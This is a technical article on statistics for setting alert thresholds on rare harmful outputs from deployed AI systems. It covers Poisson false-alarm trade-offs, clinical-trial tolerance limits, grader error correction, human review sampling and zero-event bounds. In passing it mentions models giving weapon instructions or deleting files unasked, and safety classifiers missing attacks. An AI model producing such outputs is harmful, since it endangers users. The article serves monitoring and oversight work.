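# Setting alert thresholds for rare harmful outputs from deployed AI systems

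## What an alert threshold is and what it can get wrong

A small share of the responses from any AI system deployed to the public will do harm. A chatbot may explain how to build a weapon, or a coding assistant may delete files that nobody asked it to touch. Operators cannot prevent every harmful response or read every response, but they can check a sample and count the harmful responses in it. An alert threshold is the count, chosen in advance, at which someone must investigate the cause. Factories have long used such thresholds to monitor production lines, and companies that run clinical trials use them to monitor missed visits and allergic reactions.

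A serious harm may occur only five times a week, or not at all in a new model's first month, which is too few events to show whether the model is behaving normally. The operator also has to rely on figures from earlier models, tests before release, or the judgement of people who know the system. The main difficulty in setting a threshold is deciding how far to trust that other information.

### Outputs, rates and three kinds of threshold

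A harmful output is a response that meets a fixed written definition of harm. The unit is the assistant turn, one reply by the system to one message, so a conversation with three harmful replies adds three to the count. A grader, either a person or another model, labels each output as harmful or not, and its mistakes push the count up or down. Exposure is the number of turns graded. The rate, written λ, is the long-run number of harmful outputs per 100,000 turns. The operator can't observe the rate directly and has to estimate it from the count. Five harmful outputs in 100,000 turns could easily come from a true rate of 3 or of 8.

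The rate is also an average over whatever users ask. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available, safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave one answer per request, choosing the most likely word at each step, 1.6 percent of its answers were harmful. When the researchers instead drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could shift the chance of harm by several orders of magnitude. A deployed model's rate can therefore rise without any change to the model, because users have started asking for different things or wording their requests differently.

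Harmful outputs that are very rare per query can still occur regularly when a system handles many queries. Angell and colleagues calculate that a chance of one in a million per query, at a million queries a day, produces one harmful output a day on average. They also put the chance of at least one such output on a given day at roughly 1, but it is about 63 percent, so more than a third of days pass without any. The expected number approximates that chance only when it is far below one. At a billion queries a day, the same model would produce a thousand harmful outputs a day. The one-in-a-million rate is 0.1 per 100,000, so an operator that grades 100,000 turns a week would find a harmful output only about every ten weeks, even though the model produces at least one a day on average.

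People use the word "threshold" for three different numbers here, and it pays to keep them apart.

A score cut-off determines whether a single output counts as harmful. It is needed because many graders return a score instead of a yes or no. The grader that Angell and colleagues used returns 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted an output as harmful if it scored at least 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.5, the number of outputs counted as harmful would have been the same or higher, even though the models were unchanged.

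The tolerance limit is the highest rate of harmful outputs the operator will accept. It depends on how bad the operator judges the harm to be and what the operator would have to give up to reduce the rate. Data can inform that judgement, but the operator has to make it.

The alarm threshold is the count, or sometimes the probability, at which an investigation must start. It depends on exposure, so an operator that doubles the number of graded turns must also raise the alarm count, while the tolerance limit stays the same.

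Suppose an operator grades 100,000 turns every week. The normal rate is 5, the tolerance limit is 10, and the operator wants to catch a rise to 15. Call this the standard case. The figures are hypothetical and chosen for easy arithmetic.

### False alarms and missed events

In industrial quality control, a process is "in control" when its results vary only by chance and "out of control" when something specific is driving them. Kilaru, Amodio and colleagues (2023) apply these terms to clinical trials in *An Overview of Current Statistical Methods for Implementing Quality Tolerance Limits*. They consider a limit good if it is unlikely to be crossed when the process is in control and likely to be crossed when it is not. The two possible errors are a false alarm, which is an alarm while the true rate is at its normal level, and a missed event, which is a period when the true rate is above the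 tolerance limit and no alarm sounds.

The Poisson distribution puts numbers on both. It describes counts of rare events that happen independently of each other at a steady rate. With exposure t in units of 100,000 turns, the probability of exactly x harmful outputs is

P(x) = e^(−λt) (λt)^x / x!

and in the standard case t is 1 for each week. Three possible alarm thresholds then perform as follows.

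| Investigate at a count of | False alarm in a week at rate 5 | Missed event in a week at rate 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| 11 or more | 1.4% | 11.8% |
| 14 or more | 0.07% | 36.3% |

A threshold of 8 would cause a false alarm about once every seven or eight weeks. A threshold of 14 would cause one about once in 27 years, but would miss a tripled rate in more than a third of the weeks it lasted. Reducing both false alarms and misses requires more exposure or better information about the rate from other sources, because changing the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

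The tolerance limit applies to the true rate, while the alert threshold applies to the weekly count, so the threshold need not be 11, the first count above the limit. If the true rate were exactly 10, the weekly count would be 10 or lower 58 percent of the time. A weekly count from 100,000 turns cannot reliably distinguish a rate just above the limit from one just below it, so the standard case uses a definite rise, to 15, as the one to catch. A rate between 5 and 10 has risen but is still tolerable. At a rate of 8, a threshold of 11 triggers an alert in 18 percent of weeks. These alerts are not false alarms by the definition above, and they might be useful if an investigator found the cause of the rise.

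The Poisson formula assumes that harmful outputs occur independently, but they tend to arrive in clumps, for instance when one persistent user draws out several in a single conversation. This makes high counts more frequent than the table shows. Operators also usually monitor more than one kind of harm, which raises the chance of a false alarm. With twenty independent counts, each with a 1.4 percent chance of a false alarm in a normal week, there would be at least one false alarm in 24 percent of normal weeks.

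### Quality tolerance limits in clinical trials

The closest model for this kind of limit comes from drug research. The sponsor of a clinical trial, the company or institution responsible for it, receives data from many hospitals and cannot check every entry with equal care. In EMA's *Reflection paper on risk based quality management in clinical trials* (2013), inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency argued that perfection in every part of a trial would cost too much, and that sponsors should define acceptable variation in advance for the things that matter most. How much variation is acceptable depends on the purpose of the measurement. In one of their examples, a procedure due 60 minutes after a dose may have to happen within one to three minutes of that time if it is meant to track how the drug moves through the body, while a blood-pressure check due at the same time can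 be 15 minutes early or late.

Three years later the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree common technical rules, added the idea to its guideline on good clinical practice. The European version of that revision, EMA's *Guideline for good clinical practice E6(R2)* (2016), took effect on 14 June 2017. *Quality Tolerance Limits’ Place in the Quality Management System* (Wolfs, Bojarski and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the clause. Sponsors should set limits beforehand to find "systematic issues that can impact subject safety or reliability of trial results", and crossing a limit should trigger an evaluation of whether action is needed. A crossing does not stop the trial, but the sponsor has to summarise the important crossings, and the response to them, in the final trial report.

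Bhagat, Bojarski and colleagues (2020), in *Quality Tolerance Limits*, turned this short clause into a procedure on behalf of TransCelerate, a consortium of drug companies. By the first participant's first visit, the sponsor should set the limits, give a reason for each, and plan what happens when the data cross it. There should be few limits, because each additional one takes attention from the others. Wolfs and colleagues report that one to five per trial is typical.

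Bhagat and colleagues also suggest an early action threshold, a second, lower line that gives the team time to intervene before the data reach the limit. Kilaru and colleagues illustrate the difference with a trial of 300 people in which past experience suggests that 4 percent, or 12 people, will stop taking the drug early. The fixed limit, which marks what the sponsor will not accept, is 12 percent, or 36 people. The warning line marks a count that would be surprising if the true rate were the expected 4 percent. It sits at the 95th percentile of what chance would produce at that rate, so it moves as data accumulate and reaches about 18 people by the end of enrolment. When Kilaru and colleagues set the true rate at 20 percent, the count crossed the warning line early in the trial, while there was still time to act.

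A fixed limit can cause false alarms when there is little data. In another example from Kilaru and colleagues, a trial is expected to have 30 serious departures from its protocol, and the limit is 45, or 1.5 times the expected number. A normal trial exceeded that ratio early on, when few participants had enrolled, and later fell back below it. Kilaru and colleagues recommend waiting for more than 30 participants before interpreting such a chart. The same problem arises in AI monitoring. If an operator graded only 10,000 turns and the true rate was the normal 5 per 100,000, it would find two or more harmful outputs 9 percent of the time. The apparent rate would then be at least 20 per 100,000, above the tolerance limit of 10.

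A team can also get early warning by tracking a more common event. Wolfs and colleagues describe three trials in which a patient who missed two or more disease evaluations in a row could be lost to the main analysis. The sponsors set the tolerance limits for that outcome between 0.3 and 1.1 percent of patients. Limits this low give a team little notice, so the teams also tracked patients who had missed at least one evaluation, with thresholds of 20 to 35 percent. An AI operator could similarly track a milder or less complete form of a serious harm, provided that the milder form rises first.

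Each of these limits needs an expected value, which usually comes from past trials. Kilaru and colleagues read the ICH guidelines as calling for historical data, but the clause in E6(R2) refers only to the medical and statistical characteristics of the variables and to the design of the trial. Sponsors look for past figures anyway, because a limit is hard to justify without them. They often find none, since new treatments and rare diseases have no comparable trials. Where past trials do exist, Bhagat and colleagues advise sponsors to match them on disease, phase and patient population, to prefer recent ones, and to drop extreme outliers. Dropping outliers helps to describe an ordinary trial, but it also hides how much trials can differ, and a new trial may itself be an outlier.

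More fundamentally, Wolfs and colleagues question how well even plentiful data from past trials applies to a new one, since each trial has its own patients, drug and sites. A factory can measure its normal variation directly because it repeats the same process on the same machines. A new AI model differs from its predecessors in much the same way as a new trial differs from past ones. Wolfs and colleagues prefer to work from consequences, asking how much missing data the planned analysis can tolerate before it fails. Similarly, the tolerance limit for an AI system should depend on the damage the harm does. But this approach does not give the operator the normal rate needed to calculate how often an alarm will be false.

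The later revision, E6(R3), keeps the mechanism but changes the wording. The ICH adopted it in January 2025, and its main part has applied in the European Union since 23 July 2025. EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) says sponsors should set "pre-specified acceptable ranges" where relevant, and gives quality tolerance limits as an example. Data outside the range still call for an evaluation. The industry bodies ACRO and TransCelerate explain in *Acceptable Ranges for Clinical Trials* (2025) that sponsors may have seen the older limits as inflexible, and that a range can change during a trial if the sponsor documents its reasons. They concede that this gives regulators fewer clear-cut thresholds to inspect against. The guideline is stricter than this reading, since it retains the word "pre-specified". The stricter version is safer for AI operators to copy, because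 an operator that may widen the range after an alarm can explain away any alarm.

### Prior, posterior and predictive distribution

The table of false alarms above assumes that the normal rate, λ, is known to be 5. For a new model, that rate is a guess. Bayesian statistics describes the uncertainty about λ as a probability distribution, which data can then update. This distribution is called the prior before the update and the posterior after it. The predictive distribution gives the probability of each possible next count, allowing for both chance and uncertainty about λ.

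For Poisson counts the convenient prior is the gamma distribution, a family of curves over positive numbers with two parameters, a and b. Gamma(a, b) has mean a/b and variance a/b². As a function of λ its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ), and the Poisson probability of x events in t units of exposure is proportional to λ^x e^(−λt). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two, which gives λ^(a+x−1) e^(−(b+t)λ), another gamma curve. So the whole update is a matter of addition:

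prior Gamma(a, b), with x events in t units of exposure, gives posterior Gamma(a + x, b + t).

A Gamma(*a*, *b*) prior acts as if the operator had already seen *a* events in *b* units of exposure. In the standard case, Gamma(10, 2) has mean 5 and carries as much information as two earlier weeks with ten harmful outputs in total. Its effective sample size, the amount of data that would carry the same information, is 200,000 turns.

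If the weekly rate of harmful outputs has a Gamma(a, b) prior, the predicted count over t weeks follows a negative binomial distribution with mean at/b and variance 1 + t/b times the mean. For Gamma(10, 2) and one week, the mean is 5 and the variance is 7.5, whereas a Poisson count with a known rate of 5 has a variance of 5. The chance of 11 or more harmful outputs is 3.8 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for the Poisson count. An operator who doesn't know the normal rate should therefore expect high counts more often, some by chance and some because the rate was above 5 all along.

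Kilaru and colleagues used the equivalent method for proportions, with a beta distribution as the prior and a beta-binomial as the predictive distribution. They derived the prior, Beta(13.6, 58.5), from past figures on protocol deviations, and it carries about as much weight as data from 72 participants. They set the fixed limit at the 95th percentile of the historical data, 27.17 percent of participants, and the warning line at the 80th percentile of the predictive distribution.

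The weight of the prior can decide whether anyone investigates. Suppose a week in the standard case brings 12 harmful outputs, and the operator investigates when the probability of a rate above 10 is greater than one half. Starting from Gamma(10, 2), the posterior is Gamma(22, 3), which has mean 7.3 and puts the probability of a rate above 10 at 5 percent. An operator that trusts its earlier records less might start from Gamma(1, 0.2), which also has mean 5 but weighs only as much as 20,000 turns. Its posterior is Gamma(13, 1.2), with mean 10.8 and a probability of 58 percent. Only the second operator investigates, although both expected 5 harmful outputs and saw 12.

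## Counting harmful outputs with an imperfect grader

The comparison between those two operators assumed that the count of 12 harmful outputs was correct. But an operator that grades 100,000 turns a week will usually have a model grade them, so it counts the model's flags rather than harmful outputs. The model flags some harmless turns and misses some harmful ones.

Sensitivity is the share of harmful turns that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of harmless turns that it leaves unflagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless turns that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged turns that are harmful. It depends on how common harm is in the traffic as well as on the grader, because when harm is rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

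Suppose 10 of 100,000 turns are harmful, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent. It flags 9 of the harmful turns and about 100 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so its precision is about 8 percent.

| Situation | True flags | False flags | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful turns, specificity 99.9% | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| 20 harmful turns, specificity 99.9% | 18 | 100 | 118 |
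| 10 harmful turns, specificity 99.8% | 9 | 200 | 209 |

The number of flags rises by only about 8 percent if the number of harmful outputs doubles, but it nearly doubles if the grader's specificity falls by a tenth of a percentage point.

In the standard case, this grader would make a tripled rate hard to detect. It would produce about 104 flags a week at the normal rate of 5 and about 113 at a rate of 15, a difference smaller than the ordinary weekly variation. To keep false alarms to 1.4 percent of weeks, the operator would have to set the threshold at 128 flags, and would then miss a tripled rate in 90 percent of weeks, compared with 12 percent for a perfect grader. A grader that missed half of all harmful turns but never flagged a harmless one would do much better, missing the tripled rate in 38 percent of weeks with a threshold of 7 flags and the same false-alarm rate.

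Pinterest faces the same problem in estimating what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has done this daily for over a year, using a language model to label the sample. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1 percent of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of all flags false. Missed violations matter less, because a sensitivity of 90 percent lowers the estimate by only a tenth, however rare violations are. The team therefore writes the model's instructions to minimise false positives, as long as sensitivity stays acceptable.

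### Correcting the count

If the operator knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards from flags to harms. Let p be the true share of harmful turns, q the share flagged, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Then q = s·p + f·(1 − p), and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. In the example, q is 0.00109 and f is 0.001, so p is 0.00009 / 0.899, or 10 per 100,000, which matches the true rate.

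The corrected estimate is unreliable because its numerator is a small difference between two nearly equal numbers. Chance alone moves the weekly flag count by about 10 in either direction, as much as the quantity being estimated. Even if the operator knew the grader's error rates exactly, the estimate would fall below zero in about 18 percent of weeks. In practice, the operator has to estimate f from harmless turns that people have checked. If they check 10,000 turns and find that the grader wrongly flagged 12 instead of the expected 10, the corrected rate becomes −12 per 100,000. With 8 wrong flags, it becomes 32 per 100,000.

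An approximate formula for the variance, which Dobi and colleagues give, shows where the uncertainty comes from:

Var(p) ≈ [Var(q) + p²·Var(s) + (1 − p)²·Var(f)] / (s − f)².

When p is tiny, the sensitivity term almost vanishes, while the false-positive term keeps nearly its full weight. For the false-positive term to contribute a standard error of only 2 per 100,000, people would have to check about three million harmless turns. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend running a small pilot to find which kind of error adds more uncertainty, then devoting most of the human labels to measuring it. For rare harms, that means labeling mostly harmless turns, which are easy to find.

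*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of a different weakness, a small denominator, which occurs when the grader does little better than guessing. The denominator here is 0.899, large enough to avoid that weakness, but a good grader does not prevent the problem in the numerator.

Negative rates appear in published work. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a film catalogue where specificity was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. Its specificity was 91 out of 94, so any flag rate below 3.2 percent becomes an estimate of zero. This would be dangerous in an alarm system, because a truncated estimate looks the same on a chart as a week without harm.

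By default, Dobi and colleagues report the uncorrected figure and monitor the error rates separately. They apply the correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the grader's bias approaches the smallest change they need to detect. The example's grader is far above the first threshold, since false positives make up more than nine tenths of its flags. But the correction would be too noisy to use, so the operator would do better to improve the grader or have people check its flags.

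### OpenAI's estimates for sensitive conversations

Harms this rare do occur in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 percent of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The corresponding figure for messages, 0.05 percent, also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so dividing one suicide figure by the other would be meaningless.

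A share of 0.01 percent is 10 per 100,000, the same rate as in the worked example. At that rate, a detector with a specificity of 99.9 percent would flag about ten ordinary messages for every message that showed such signs. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly, and that future figures may not be comparable with these. Because OpenAI published no sensitivity, specificity or margin of error, the figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

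They also describe what users write, not how the model replies, and most of the replies may be good. The rate of harmful outputs is the share of messages that are at risk multiplied by the share of those that get a bad reply. OpenAI gives only relative changes for the second factor. It estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the replies that fell short of its standards by 65 percent in conversations about suicide and self-harm. If the earlier model had answered a tenth of at-risk messages badly (an invented figure), then 50 at-risk messages per 100,000 would have led to 5 bad replies before the update and 1.75 after it. If the share of at-risk messages then doubled, the rate would rise to 3.5 with no change in the model. An operator that tracks both factors can tell which one caused a change in the rate.

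OpenAI's updated model gave compliant replies to 91 percent of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, which OpenAI chose for their difficulty. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built such tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

Even experts can disagree about the right label. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI and agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 percent of the time. These were serious and often difficult cases. Agreement would be far higher on a random sample of chats, since nearly all of them are harmless, but most of the harmful outputs an operator counts will come from the difficult cases. Two clinicians applying the same guidelines could therefore produce noticeably different counts, so the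 operator needs a written definition that settles borderline cases before setting a threshold.

### Human review of flags and of random samples

The simplest remedy is for people to read the flagged turns. In the standard case there are about 104 a week, which one person could manage. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they remove every false flag, and the operator counts only confirmed harms, about 4.5 a week at the normal rate and 13.5 after a tripling. An alarm at 10 confirmed harms would then be false in 1.7 percent of normal weeks and miss the rise in 13.5 percent of weeks at the tripled rate, which is nearly as good as with a perfect grader.

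Reviewing only flagged outputs does not show which failures the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader in a live transaction service that caught about a fifth of the known patterns of failure and flagged nothing in one batch. The paper concludes that, without independent human labels, a flag rate of zero puts no bound on the true rate. That conclusion is too strong if the operator knows the grader's sensitivity, but an operator that reviews only flagged outputs does not know it.

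People therefore also need to read a random sample of unflagged turns. When harm is this rare, the sample can't give a precise estimate of how many harmful turns the grader missed. If reviewers read 5,000 unflagged turns and find nothing, the grader could still be missing as many as 60 harmful turns per 100,000. The sample mainly helps detect large failures, such as when the grader does not recognise a new kind of harm.

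Reviewers' time is better spent if the operator groups turns by the grader's score and samples each group at its own rate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this for online comments. People label a random sample from each group, and the operator combines the results in proportion to the groups' sizes. The estimate is unbiased even if the scores are poor, because people decide the labels, though poor scores waste labels. Pinterest similarly samples individual items, favouring those with high risk scores and many views, then weights each by the inverse of its chance of selection. Across three policy areas, this put 6 to 11 times as many violations into the sample. But in a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, favouring some items very strongly made the margin of error almost three times as wide, because a few items that were unlikely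 to be picked had very large weights.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and they are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment on a medical labelling platform where 20 percent of the unlabelled images were positive. The researchers varied the share of positives among practice items that came with feedback. Labellers missed fewer positives when that share was 50 percent rather than 20, and when they gave a probability instead of a yes or no. An AI operator could copy this by mixing known harmful turns into the review queue. It should also hide the grader's verdict from reviewers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* notes that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which pulls people towards agreeing with it.

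### Combining many machine labels with few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is a general method for using both kinds of label. People label a small random sample, and the grader labels both that sample and a much larger one. In the version that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives, the estimate is

p = (harmful share in the small sample) + w × (flagged share in the large sample − flagged share in the small sample).

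If the small sample happens to contain proportionally fewer flags than the large one, it probably also contains fewer harms than usual, so the formula adjusts the estimate upwards by an amount that depends on the weight w. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed w, even if the machine labels are biased. Treating the machine labels as correct, by contrast, can bias the estimate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, tried this on several real tasks, and every resulting confidence interval missed the true value.

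How many human labels the method saves depends on the grader. When harms are rare and the machine-labelled sample is very large, the best w reduces the variance by a fraction roughly equal to the grader's sensitivity times its precision. For the example's grader, that is 0.9 × 0.08, or 7 percent, which is hardly worth the extra work. Setting w to 1 would make the variance ten times as large as with human labels alone. If precision were also 90 percent, the best w would reduce the variance by 81 percent, and the operator could get the same accuracy from about a fifth of the human labels.

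The standard demonstrations involve common failures. glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a statistical software package, simulates a chatbot with 100 machine labels and 20 human labels a week. This approach works because 28 percent of the simulated conversations contain a hallucination. If a harm occurred in 10 of 100,000 turns, people labeling 20 turns a week would find about one case every ten years. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) uses machine predictions to choose which items people should label next. On one rare-event dataset, its confidence intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have.

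Lee and colleagues also object that prediction-powered estimates can become biased if the human-labelled sample comes from different traffic than the large one, for instance from last month or from a previous model. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works after such a change as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But when the harm is rare, a small change in specificity is enough to shift the estimate by more than the true rate of harm, so the operator needs fresh human labels with either method.

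### Setting the cut-off for a single output

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the score cut-off. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, show how to choose one from labelled examples. Their monitor scores a response or conversation as it unfolds, with a lower score meaning less safe, and raises a flag the first time the score drops below the cut-off. The operator picks a tolerable false-alarm rate, here the chance of flagging a safe conversation, and takes the highest cut-off for which

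n/(n + 1) × (share of n safe examples flagged) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ target.

With 99 safe examples and a target of 5 percent, the cut-off may flag at most four of them. The added 1/(n + 1) allows for the small sample and also sets a minimum sample size. A target of 0.1 percent, the false-positive rate of the example's grader, needs at least 999 safe examples, even if none of them is flagged. This rule keeps the false-alarm rate below the target on average across sets of examples. A stricter version uses an upper confidence bound to keep the rate below the target in, say, 95 percent of such sets, but its cut-off is more cautious and it usually needs more examples.

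The same method can limit missed harms if the examples are harmful outputs. To keep the share missed to 1 percent, an operator needs at least 99 examples, and may not have that many if the harm is rare. Using examples from deliberate attacks on the model would break the method's main assumption, that the examples come from the same distribution as live traffic.

In tests by Schirmer and colleagues, the cut-offs kept false alarms at or below the target, but how much harm they caught depended on the scorer. A small model trained for the specific dataset caught nearly all harmful responses. Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier from Meta, caught fewer than 80 percent of the successful attacks in a set of conversations with human testers. The false-alarm targets in one experiment ranged from 5 to 50 percent. Such targets may suit a monitor that pauses a response for a second check,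 but they are far too loose for counting a rare harm, since 5 percent of 100,000 harmless turns is 5,000 false flags. An operator that uses one grader for both jobs should set a separate cut-off for each.

### Keeping the grader fixed

Flag counts from different weeks can be compared against the same threshold only if the same grader produced them. When Dobi and colleagues tested several language models on the same expert-labelled items for one policy, the sensitivity of Gemini 3.1 Pro was 18 percentage points higher than that of Claude Opus 4.6, and its false-positive rate was 6 points higher. Swapping one for the other could trigger or suppress an alert even if the monitored system had not changed.

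The obvious answer is to keep the grader's model version, instructions and cut-off fixed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often new models would misbehave. They fixed the grader's instructions before release and ran the same procedure on real traffic afterwards. They describe the resulting rates as outputs of validated but possibly imperfect procedures.

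Freezing the grader keeps its error consistent but doesn't remove it, and a consistent error can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. If both measurements contained 100 false flags per 100,000 turns, true rates of 5 and 15 would appear as about 104 and 113, and the forecast would look very accurate. A frozen grader can also get worse when users raise new subjects or a new model writes in a different style. Pinterest therefore tests its grader on refreshed sets of expert labels and sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. When an alert fires, the team relabels the same items and has specialists check those that moved the estimate most before treating the rise as real. If the grader has to change, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same turns for a few weeks and relabel past samples with the new one.

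### Denominators and complaints

The choice of denominator can change the apparent trend in harm. Suppose each turn has a 10 in 100,000 chance of harm, independently of the others. A user who sends 20 messages a week then has about a 0.2 percent chance of a harmful reply that week, and one who sends 40 has about a 0.4 percent chance. If people start using the system more, the share of users harmed rises while the rate per turn stays flat. Conversely, if an operator gains many customers who only write code, its rate of bad replies about suicide per turn falls, even though the same number of distressed people get them. For that harm, it is better to measure the model by bad replies per 1,000 at-risk messages and the damage by the number of people affected.

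The operator also has to know which traffic its sample leaves out. Williams and colleagues report rates per 100,000 turns and grade only the last assistant turn of each sampled conversation. They exclude temporary chats, business and API traffic, conversations with attachments, and users who have not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They say that their rates best describe the remaining traffic. A threshold based on such a sample gives little warning of a harm that occurs mainly in conversations with attachments.

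User complaints don't depend on the grader, but they have a worse problem, because nobody knows what share of harms people report. If there are 1,000 harmful outputs a week and users report 2 percent of them, the operator receives 20 complaints. A news story that raises reporting to 4 percent doubles the complaints even if the system hasn't changed. Some harms are rarely reported because the user wanted the output, such as instructions for building a weapon. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the measured prevalence of violations. A fall in complaints is therefore not evidence that the rate of harmful outputs has fallen. Complaints are still useful for discovering harms that nobody had thought to define, and one credible report of a grave harm can justify an investigation by itself.

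## What few or zero recorded events show by themselves

Suppose the grader works well, and the operator has graded 100,000 turns from a new model without finding a harmful output. The observed rate is zero, but a model with a true rate of 1 per 100,000 would also produce no harmful outputs in a sample of that size 37 percent of the time. The operator needs to know which rates are consistent with this result before it brings in figures from elsewhere.

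### The rule of three

If each of n turns has the same small chance p of harm, independently of the others, the chance that none is harmful is (1 − p)^n. That chance shrinks as p grows, and it reaches 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

When a sample of n turns contains no harmful outputs, statisticians take 3/n as a 95 percent upper bound on the true rate, because at any higher rate more than 95 percent of samples that size would contain at least one. This is called the rule of three. For 100,000 clean turns, the bound is 3 per 100,000. The 3 is replaced by 2.3 for 90 percent confidence and by 4.6 for 99 percent. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, for series of more than 30 patients.

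*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits a well-known example in which a contrast agent, a dye that makes organs visible on a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients, and none reacts. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8 percent, which is 12 times the risk of the old agent. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78 percent chance of no reactions among 167 patients, so the absence of reactions is almost no evidence that the new agent is safer.

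The 3 in the rule of three is an upper bound on the expected count. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) points out that people sometimes mistake it for a limit on the next count. If the true rate were 3 per 100,000 turns, the next 100,000 turns would contain more than three harmful outputs 35 percent of the time.

### One, two and five events

The same reasoning works for any count. The upper bound for x events is the rate at which a count of x or fewer has a 5 percent chance. The lower bound is the rate at which a count of x or more has a 5 percent chance. For 100,000 turns, the Poisson distribution gives these bounds per 100,000:

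| Harmful outputs found | Lower 95% bound | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 6.30 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 10.51 |

For other sample sizes, the operator divides the bounds by the exposure t. For example, five harmful outputs in 20,000 turns give bounds of 9.9 and 52.6 per 100,000 turns.

In the standard case, the normal rate is 5 harmful outputs a week and the tolerance limit is 10. Even an ordinary week with 5 harmful outputs gives an upper bound on the rate just above the limit. The upper bound is below 10 only if the count is 4 or fewer, and the lower bound is above 10 only if the count is 16 or more. At this level of confidence, counts from 5 to 15 don't show whether the true rate is above or below the limit, and more than half of normal weeks fall in that range.

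Outside knowledge can turn a tiny count into strong evidence. *Meta-analysis of aggregate data on medical events* (Holzhauer, 2017) gives an example from the first human trial of the drug TGN1412. All six volunteers given the drug had a cytokine storm, a violent immune reaction that put them in intensive care, and neither of the two given a placebo did. If six of the eight would have reacted regardless of what they were given, the chance of all six being in the drug group was one in 28, or 3.6 percent, which is above the usual 2.5 percent threshold for significance. But the drug was obviously the cause, because healthy people almost never have such a reaction. Similarly, one harmful output in 100,000 turns is compatible with rates from 0.05 to 4.7 per 100,000. But if the operator knew that the normal rate was one in 100 million, a sample of that size would have only a 0.1 percent chance of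 containing even one harmful output.

### Neutral priors at zero events

The 95 percent describes the method used to calculate these bounds. An operator that always uses this method will get an upper bound at or above the true rate at least 95 percent of the time. To state a probability for the rate itself, the operator needs a prior. An operator with no earlier information may look for a neutral prior, but there are several candidates, and they give different results when the count is zero.

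After 100,000 clean turns, a Gamma(a, b) prior becomes a Gamma(a, b + 1) posterior.

| Prior | Posterior mean | 95% upper bound | Chance of any harmful output in the next 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Gamma(1, 0) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 50% |
| Jeffreys, Gamma(1/2, 0) | 0.50 | 1.92 | 29% |
| Kerman's, Gamma(1/3, 0) | 0.33 | 1.47 | 21% |
| Near zero, Gamma(0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.7% |

After n turns with no recorded harmful outputs, the flat prior gives a mean harmful output rate of 1/n and a 95% upper bound of 3.0/n, while the Jeffreys prior gives a mean of 0.5/n and an upper bound of 1.92/n.

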